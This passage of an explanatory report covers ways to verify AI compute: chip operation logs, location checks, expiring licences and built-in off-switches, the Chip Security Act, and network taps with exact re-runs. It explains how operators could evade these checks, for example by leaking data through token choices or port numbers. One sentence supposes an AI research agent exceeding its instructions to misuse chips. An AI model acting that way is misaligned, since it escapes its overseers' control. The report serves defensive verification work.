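The total at A is 3,000, which is correct. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. The separate entries take up only about 30 MB for a million chips.

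The total covers all the work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. If a chip ran a chatbot before joining a training run, its earlier operations would count towards the new model. The operator can avoid this by restarting the chip, which erases its memory and sets its count to zero.

But restarting would also allow compute structuring, in which the operator trains up to the legal limit, restarts the chips, and loads the saved weights as if they were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock would record a hash of all incoming data. An auditor would have to confirm that the data had an innocent source, or that it had existed for a minimum time, such as three months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, an operator who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months.

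The interlock could admit small amounts of unexplained data if it kept a running total. The total allowed would have to be small, because the changes produced by LoRA fine-tuning can be much smaller than the model.

The scheme assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the count could come from performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or power use. Power use would be a poor choice against a dishonest operator, as Kimpson and colleagues' energy calculation showed. Using performance counters or reading the code requires trust in the accelerator. Reading the code does so because the chip has to run the code as written.

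### Accounting for all of a chip's time

A log attached to one model doesn't show that the operator trained no others, because the operator could keep a second model and its log secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the devices could support the broader claim that nobody has trained a model above some threshold on a given set of chips. To check this, the verifier would need records for every chip in the set over the whole period the claim covers.

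Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If verified records account for 99% of the chips' time, the remaining time is enough for only 2.6 × 10²³ operations, about a fortieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. If the records account for only 60%, the remaining time is enough for slightly more than 10²⁵, so the records can't rule out a training run above the threshold.

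The records need to account for both time and operations. Decode for a single user, for example, may use only 1% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so counting operations alone would suggest that the other 99% was available for hidden work. If the records covered only time, an operator could run hidden training on the arithmetic units when they would otherwise be idle.

An interlock could deal with both problems if it recorded every instruction entering the chip, because an undeclared program would then appear in the record. Without that record, the verifier could repeat some of the declared work to find out how long it should take, but small hidden jobs might still go undetected. Either way, the claim covers only chips with guarantee processors.

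### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

Security Level 5, or SL5, is a proposed level of protection for AI developers against the most capable governments. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) envisage an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Their preliminary draft aims mainly to prevent the theft or sabotage of advanced models, but several of its requirements are also relevant to covert use of AI accelerators.

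| Requirement for the accelerator | Current NVIDIA products |
|---|---|
| A built-in identity key and attestation | Available since Hopper |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer can run | Available |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Missing on Hopper, available on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| The accelerator itself controls who can read its memory | Blackwell depends on the host's processor |
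| Only signed programs can run | Blackwell depends on the host's processor |
| Protection against harmful combinations of permitted operations | Missing |
| Protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even when an attacker controls the host. On Blackwell, an attacker who broke the protected environment in the host's processor could also defeat the GPU's memory isolation. The table's sixth requirement concerns operations that are harmless on their own but could together leak a model's weights. The draft suggests approving whole sequences of tasks, as Dhar and colleagues do, or combining operations into larger programs that the developer checks in advance.

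A rule that only signed programs can run would stop an intruder, even one with an administrator's password, from starting a cryptocurrency miner or a training job. It wouldn't restrain an operator who holds the signing keys. The rule also applies only to the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models. Elsewhere in the secure network, the draft lets AI models run experiments with code that hasn't passed full human review, but only in confined environments. An AI research agent that exceeded its instructions would therefore have more opportunity to misuse chips there.

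Buyers would test a sample of accelerators on delivery, for instance by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Developers would have to request the features years in advance, because manufacturers can't add most of them to a finished chip. The draft is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, but it leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be ready by then.

### Prototypes and vendor support

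Attestation and confidential computing are commercial products, though software support can lag behind the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode for Blackwell in August 2025, but NVIDIA (2025) listed only single-GPU modes for that generation in release notes from the same month. These features seem to reduce speed only slightly. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown on Blackwell across a range of inference tests with one model, Qwen 3.5.

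Nertney and Gilson describe work on attesting all the GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as one system. They also report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) warns that manufacturers and cloud companies are designing these systems with limited input from the wider security community.

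The flexHEG design is much less advanced. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne described in April 2025 took detailed power measurements, but the interlock and automatic checks were still only planned. They estimated that an outside team could develop a working system for $10–100 million. Designing the guarantee processor might be the largest single task and could take 10–40 person-years.

They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but thought it would take two to four years even if the new parts fitted easily into existing servers. If manufacturers had to build the system into their chips, those chips might take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. The manufacturer would have to sign even a firmware-only version.

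### Whether to trust the monitoring hardware

Anyone who relies on NVIDIA's attestation has to trust NVIDIA at almost every step. The company installs the keys, signs the firmware and publishes the approved values, and most of the firmware is closed. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or a government compelled the company to use them, malicious firmware could pass every check in the exchange above.

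Outsiders can verify little of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to infer how the system works from intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU. It couldn't establish which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents name different ones. A cloud customer may accept having to trust NVIDIA this much, but a government that regards the United States as a rival probably wouldn't. Timing-based attestation doesn't rely on the manufacturer's keys, but other processors nearby could help a device pass the test.

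Petrie and Aarne propose putting the monitoring in a small processor with a public design. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random and compare scans of them with that design. Some of the monitoring could run on reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure might make hidden changes easier to find. The system could also use three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result, so that one dishonest manufacturer couldn't falsify it alone. These measures are most useful against deliberate backdoors, since a design made in good faith can still contain unnoticed mistakes.

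Rules for updates would also have to prevent any one party from taking control. The processor might accept new firmware only if four out of five governments had signed it. But then two governments could block an urgent security fix by withholding their signatures.

A monitoring processor is also a new target for attackers. The processor might be able to read a model's weights and stop the accelerator, so a single flaw could expose or disable every chip that uses the design. In Petrie and Aarne's encryption scheme, each device uses one key for everything it sends, so an attacker who broke into one device could also read data that other devices sent to its neighbours. The attacker could also forge messages from those senders, although the devices could limit this by periodically signing a summary of what they had sent.

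The risk depends on what the processor is able to do. If it only signs statements, a flaw could produce false evidence or leak data, but couldn't shut down a data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the mechanism that destroys secrets after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A processor that can also block unauthorised work offers stronger protection against covert use, but an attacker who takes control of it could do its owner more harm.

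## Checking where a chip is and whether it may run

Signed reports and monitoring processors help only while a chip communicates with a verifier. Someone who holds smuggled or undeclared accelerators can keep them away from the verifier, which then has no report to check. Location checks and licences can still help. A location check shows the verifier roughly where a chip is and flags chips that stop replying. A licence allows a chip to do a certain amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down unless its holder obtains another licence.

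### How many chips go astray

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA's chips.

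*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The median estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, is that smuggled chips account for roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. At the upper end of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

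The range is wide because researchers have to work from the schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. If those schemes account for half of all smuggling, the true total is twice the known one, but if they account for only a tenth, it is ten times as large.

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, has few resources to track chips through these sales,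 according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### Timing a signed reply

A location check needs servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

d = vt/2

where t is the total time and v is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply returns in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

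200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km

away. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from there, so a signal through fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen.

A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km. It could be in Shenzhen, or next door on a congested network. The holder can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer, because no signal can travel faster than light and the chip can't sign the random number before receiving it. The verifier can remove most of the chance delays by repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest reply.

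Signing also takes time. If the chip needs 4 of the 10 milliseconds to sign, only 6 are left for the signal to travel, so the chip is within 600 km. The verifier should subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure the chip can't sign faster. Otherwise the holder could speed up the signing and keep the chip farther away than the verifier calculates.

The formula also assumes a signal speed. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds could come from almost 1,500 km away over a chain of radio links. A cautious verifier would use this higher speed. Even with fibre, a data centre 100 km from a restricted border would have to reply within one millisecond to show which side it was on, so the method works better for a site in the middle of a permitted region.

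The private key has to stay inside the chip. If a smuggler copied it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could reply within a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer has to forward each random number to the chip and wait for the signature, which adds the 26 milliseconds. This delay reveals the relaying, which would undermine ordinary attestation.

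In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognising each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

A smuggler who can't fake a reply from nearby can stop the chip from replying at all. A missing reply is then a warning sign, but broken chips, retired chips and chips in data centres without an internet connection don't reply either. If a verifier tracks a million chips and 1% of the legitimately held ones stop replying each month, it has about 10,000 harmless cases a month to sort through.

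### Comparing ways to locate a chip

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the most detailed comparison of location methods, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. CSET judged each method on whether its evidence is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The comparison covers inspections in person, by post and by video, as well as inventory software and three kinds of automatic geolocation, which use satellite positioning, the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signed reply takes to arrive.

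Only in-person inspections and signal-delay measurements met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal delay, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that a delay measurement is much harder to fake. It also considers the coarser result good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

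CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than measuring signal delay did. The two methods still work best together, because a delay measurement can show that a chip may be missing, but someone has to visit the site to find out what happened to it. The comparison relies on simulated smuggling, though, and the researchers say that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. They expect the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but don't claim to know how much smuggling this would deter.

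They also recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could claim that responsibility had passed to someone else. An independent company, certified by BIS, would run the landmark servers, because a chip designer has a commercial incentive not to discover smuggling by its customers. BIS would let companies choose among adequate methods at first and could require particular ones after a trial period.

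### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the service that checks firmware and collects power and temperature readings, already uses server data and signal delay to estimate where chips are and assess whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Using it was optional until 30 November 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, far fewer than the estimated number smuggled into China in two years.

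According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The requirement applies to companies that NVIDIA knows about. A shell company that buys chips for resale has no reason to keep the software running. However, a sudden gap in the software's reports could prompt an inspection.

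The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would legally require such checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

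Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company statements as alternatives to a mechanism based on signal delay. Rehman objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits. An operator that knows the date can move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrive, or borrow enough chips to fill the gaps in its racks.

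In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Two sources give his account some independent support. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on NVIDIA's H100, and IAPS concluded that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. "Untested" is still a fairer description than "infeasible", because a demonstration doesn't establish how often the checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips.

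By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included all three. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. On 9 December it still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*).

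### Licences that run out

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check can keep running. Offline licensing prevents this by requiring the chip to get regular permission to operate. The chip holds a counter of the operations it may still perform and the public key of a licensing authority, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries under a treaty. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the exchange between the chip and the authority. In the example below, each licence is for 10²¹ operations, and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second.

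| Step | Example | Operations left |
|---|---|---|
| The chip starts and generates a random number | 71946 | 0 |
| The owner sends the number to the authority, which signs a licence for it | Licence for 71946, worth 10²¹ operations | 0 |
| The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds the allowance | Both are correct | 10²¹ |
| The chip works for ten days | 8.64 × 10²⁰ operations used | 1.36 × 10²⁰ |
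| No new licence arrives, and the chip works for another 38 hours | The rest used | 0, so the chip stops |

The chip generates a new random number for each request, so the owner cannot use a licence twice. The owner also cannot forge a licence, because each one needs the authority's signature.

The method is "offline" because the chip needs no permanent connection. The owner can send the number and the licence by any route, including on a storage device. A remote "off" command would never reach a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. With licensing, the authority only has to stop issuing licences, and doesn't need to find the chip or send it anything.

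In this design, the counter also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to move it, so the chip arrives with none of its licensed operations left.

A milder form of licensing would slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. At 1% of normal speed, 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 at full speed. A hospital could keep running a small model during a licensing dispute, but a large training run would be impractical. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related idea, geofencing, in which a chip's functions depend on whether it is inside a set boundary.

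Because the licence exchange has no time limit, a front company in Singapore could request licences and forward them to chips in Shenzhen. The authority could prevent this by requiring a successful location check before it issues each licence. A smuggled chip that did not answer the check would run out of licensed operations, and if it did answer, the delay in its reply would expose it.

### Limits on which chips may connect

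Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange results quickly, so a control could also restrict which chips may work together. Each chip would store a list of permitted chips. Before opening a fast connection, two chips would exchange signed replies, as in attestation, and each would block the connection if the other was not on its list. The manufacturer could fix the list at sale, or an authority could approve changes later. The encryption in Petrie and Aarne's interlock could also enforce the list.

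Such a limit could prevent smugglers from combining chips acquired a few at a time. It would also slow a group of chips that stayed together. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about 12 days, while a group of 256 would need about 15 months.

But the groups would still need ordinary network connections, if only to receive prompts and send replies, and with training methods such as DiLoCo, they would need to exchange updates only occasionally. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 GB, which a connection carrying 1 GB a second can transfer in 200 seconds. That would be a minor delay if the groups exchanged updates every few hours.

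The limit would therefore have to cover both slow and fast connections. At 10 MB a second, the same transfer would take five and a half hours. That would be a real obstacle, but an honest customer would wait just as long to load a new model of that size. Compressed updates would also weaken the limit.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

The protected firmware in existing chips could enforce licences, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes this as the quickest option. But an attacker who defeats one component unlocks the whole chip, so the paper proposes spreading thousands of small *security blocks* through each future chip. Each block has its own random-number generator, licence check and counter, and also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. When its allowance runs out, the block stops performing that task.

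The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. With the rest of the block, the total stays below 40,000. For 10,000 blocks, that makes at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as the H100.

The number of blocks matters because an attacker has to bypass most or all of them without damaging the circuits they control. Suppose each attempt on a block succeeds 99.9% of the time and otherwise ruins the chip. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is

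0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045%

An attacker who succeeds 99.99% of the time would unlock about 37% of chips, so the protection depends on keeping each attack slightly unreliable.

The calculation fails if one mistake affects every block. Someone who found a way to forge the authority's signature could license all 10,000 blocks at once. The paper therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

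In the version without cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a licence must contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 of the bits, or half. The eavesdropper would then have to guess about 25 of the bits in the next request, which would take up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) tries. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year, and a correct guess would allow one month's use.

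Renewing so many blocks creates traffic that the operator of a secretive data centre might not want. If 10,000 blocks each send a 16-byte random number, every chip sends out 160 KB at each renewal, and a site with 10,000 chips sends out 1.6 GB. An insider might hide stolen data in this traffic, because the numbers are supposed to look random.

Nobody has built the blocks into an accelerator, and like other changes to the chip itself, they would take years to come into wide use.

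### What a licensed chip is computing

A licence expires wherever the chip is, so it works even against a holder who isn't on record. But neither licences nor location checks cover chips that left the factory without them, so the hundreds of thousands already smuggled would probably keep working. They also don't cover chips from manufacturers outside the scheme.

Location and licence checks also reveal very little about a licensed chip in an approved place. The chip sends the same signed reply whether it is serving a chatbot or training a forbidden model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. The article concludes that location tracking creates more problems than it solves. That goes too far, because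 an export rule can depend on the country alone, but the example shows why a rule about training needs other evidence.

A developer in China can avoid the location check by renting chips in an approved data centre abroad, because the chips never move. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a Cloud Security Act to address this, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The companies would still have to recognise the misuse, which brings back the problem of classifying a tenant's workload.

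Licences limit how much work chips can do. If an authority gives each of 1,000 chips an allowance of 10²¹ operations, together they can perform no more than 10²⁴ before they need new licences, even if the operator disguises the work. This limit is firmer than an energy meter can provide, as long as the counter is reliable. But a busy chatbot service may need as many operations as a large training run, so an allowance large enough for the service would also permit the training run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that future licences could name particular model weights or approved workloads, which would require the chip to recognise what it is running.

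### The dispute over remote control

Opponents of the Chip Security Act have compared it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for US law enforcement to read messages. Security experts argued at the time that this backdoor would weaken the encryption. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that a location check decrypts nothing and that the Act doesn't require a kill switch. The location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. For data centres without an internet connection, the group suggests inspections instead.

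These rebuttals are convincing for a location check, because a server that only times signed replies can't stop a chip from running. The same objection still applies to licensing, because a government that controlled the licences could withhold them from an ally during a trade dispute, and a thief who stole the signing key could license any number of smuggled chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes dividing the key among several parties. If any three of five governments can issue a licence together, a thief has to steal three shares, and three governments have to refuse before anyone loses access. The paper also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. With a million chips in 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them, which is still enough for a large cluster.

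The paper also acknowledges the risk of outages. A network failure could keep licences from arriving, a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable the chips. It proposes storing backup copies of the key in different places, delivering licences by satellite or storage device in an emergency, and issuing licences that last for days. If each chip renewed a seven-day licence every day, the licensing service could be down for six days before the first chip stopped.

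That margin disappears if the power is cut during the failure, because the counters reset to zero. When the power returned, the data centre's accelerators would not work until new licences arrived. A counter that kept its value without power would avoid this, but it would also let a stolen chip keep running until its allowance ran out. The choice depends on whether the authority worries more about a few days of unauthorised work or a long interruption to honest customers.

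Chip companies worry most about sales. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing NBC, reports that opponents of the Act, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, fear it would reduce their exports. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS, a Washington research organisation, similarly asks whether controls inside chips would preserve global trust in American technology. China's government objects to the three bills for a different reason, calling the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

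Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued the opposite in a letter to congressional leaders. They expect reliable location checks to speed up export approvals and open new markets, because officials would have less reason to refuse a sale. All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the Act. Their argument is plausible for buyers waiting for an export licence, but less so for those who can already buy freely.

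A location check costs the buyer some privacy, while an off-switch makes the buyer dependent on the licensing authority for as long as the chips are in use. A buyer might therefore prefer a slower chip from a country that doesn't require an off-switch. Sharing the signing key with the buyer's own government could reduce that concern, but would also make it harder to withhold licences if that government broke the rules.

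## Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Licences and location checks reveal little about what a chip is computing. To learn more, a verifier can record all the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Hidden work is of little use without a way to get data in and results out. For example, a secretly trained model usually has to be copied out of the building or queried from outside before anyone benefits from it. If the verifier can account for all the data on the cables, it doesn't have to trust the chips.

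Traffic at the edge of a data centre is small enough to record. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that a group of 256 GPUs serving a language model at full capacity sends out less than 1 gigabit a second. A single H100's links to other GPUs can carry thousands of times as much.

### From a packet to an audit

In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a detailed design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues. The design puts a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The tap calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the traffic and sends only the hash to the verifier, who can't work backwards from it to the traffic. The operator has to keep the original data.

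Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and a chatbot sends one token in each packet. It writes a reply of 120 tokens to one customer and then a reply of 70 tokens to another. The first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator logs this. Months later, the verifier picks that hash at random, and the operator has to send both prompts and both replies to a secure audit facility.

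Cankaya describes the audit itself in the system overview that also proposed checking a model's weights in memory:

1. The facility rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the result differs from the verifier's hash, the operator has failed the check.
2. It runs the declared model on the same prompts to confirm that the model produces the recorded replies.
3. It checks that the work was permitted, for instance that the model is on an approved list.
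4. It releases only the verdict, so the verifier never sees the customers' data or the model.

Keeping the originals is affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second, each with about 200 bytes of packaging, sends out 40 GB a second, or about 1.26 billion GB a year. The hard drives to store a year's output would cost €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues put this at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and compression would reduce it further.

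Each hash must cover enough data to prevent the verifier from guessing the contents. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Hashing 100 packets together makes guessing impractical.

### What the secure gateway adds

A dishonest operator could leave the messages intact and hide data in how they are sent. When a server opens a connection to the outside, it chooses one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, this would leak about 160 MB a day.

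The Oxford design therefore includes a *secure gateway*, which rewrites every part of the packaging that the operator could choose freely. It replaces port numbers with random ones and keeps a table so replies still reach the right program. It holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

Whoever supplied the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number before it sees the other's, so neither side can control the result. The devices then reveal their numbers and combine them by writing a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match. If the operator's device commits to 0110 and the verifier's to 1011, the result is 1101.

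The gateway can't remove information hidden in the replies themselves. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so an operator could pick among plausible tokens to spell out a message. If the verifier knows the random numbers the model used, it can re-run the reply and catch most of this. But if it has to tolerate small numerical differences, about 0.1 bits per token can still get through. For 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that gives

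200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, the operator could send a 1 TB model out of the building in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU serves customers at full capacity and the operator manipulates every reply. It is still by far the largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues expect to remain, and closing it depends on re-running the work exactly.

### Why the same calculation can give different answers

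Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. In a common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504, and 65,503 is not available. So

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

but

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

because the chip rounds −65,503 back to −65,504. A GPU adds many products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a short multiplication whose result is 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on the A100.

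The *batch size*, the number of requests a chip processes together, can also change the order. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-search software, found that repeated runs on the same machine gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered some 16-bit GPU results by about 0.0001.

A dishonest operator can exploit a verifier that accepts any answer that is close enough. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for checking whether a company trained a model with the privacy protection it promised. Untrusted GPUs do the heavy computation, and a protected processor repeats randomly chosen steps. The system keeps a running total of the small discrepancies it finds, so that an operator can't hide a large manipulation as many small ones. It added 4.4–14.9% overhead to training language models, whereas doing everything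 on the protected processor made training eight to nine times slower.

Exact matches would remove the tolerance altogether. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several language models repeatedly and got identical results, down to the last bit, when these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the software versions
- the number format of the weights
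- the way the work was divided among GPUs
- the batch size

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but an operator could avoid those.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a complete forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter language model. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications from three generations of NVIDIA chips without error. Neither result covers a complete training run, and Cankaya's software is not yet fast enough for routine audits.

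Rounding can also help expose hidden work. If an operator slips an undeclared request into a batch, the declared requests may round differently, and an exact re-run would reveal the mismatch. The operator would have to record some of the model's intermediate numbers, because such small differences often leave the text unchanged. In Cankaya's experiments, batch size stopped affecting prefill once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, so hidden requests might go unnoticed in that case.

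### How many records to check

Re-running declared work also tightens the limit from an energy meter, but repeating all of it would require a second data centre, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
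|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million. This favours the verifier, because being caught even once would defeat a government's attempt to appear compliant.

The formula holds only if a check always recognises a false record. If checks miss half of them, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of success. Sampling is also much better at finding sustained cheating than a single incident. Suppose an operator disguises a 1 TB model as customer replies and sends it out in one day. If traffic averages 40 GB a second, the model makes up about 0.03% of the day's total, so 300 checks would have an 8% chance of finding it. The verifier would need about 10,400 checks to reach 95%, or would have to give large transfers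 special attention.

A failed check does not prove cheating either, because a hardware fault can flip a bit and the audit software may have bugs. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, since an operator could otherwise dismiss every failure as a malfunction.

### Doing without chips that both sides trust

The audit still needs computers, and each side may suspect the other of tampering with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as a serious obstacle and calls a computing facility trusted by all parties "a tall order".

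Cankaya argues that rival governments should stop trying to build such chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices.

In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own equipment and checks the other's. The verifier's tap sends its hashes through an optical splitter, which gives the operator an identical copy. The operator calculates the same hashes and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides have to inspect the splitter, but it contains no electronics in which to hide anything. It can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both.

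The audit facility applies the same idea to whole computers. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster. All three clusters receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the building only if their results match. Even an untrusted GPU can do the heavy calculations, provided that a simpler, trusted device keeps the operator's claimed answer from it, so that the GPU has to compute the answer rather than copy it.

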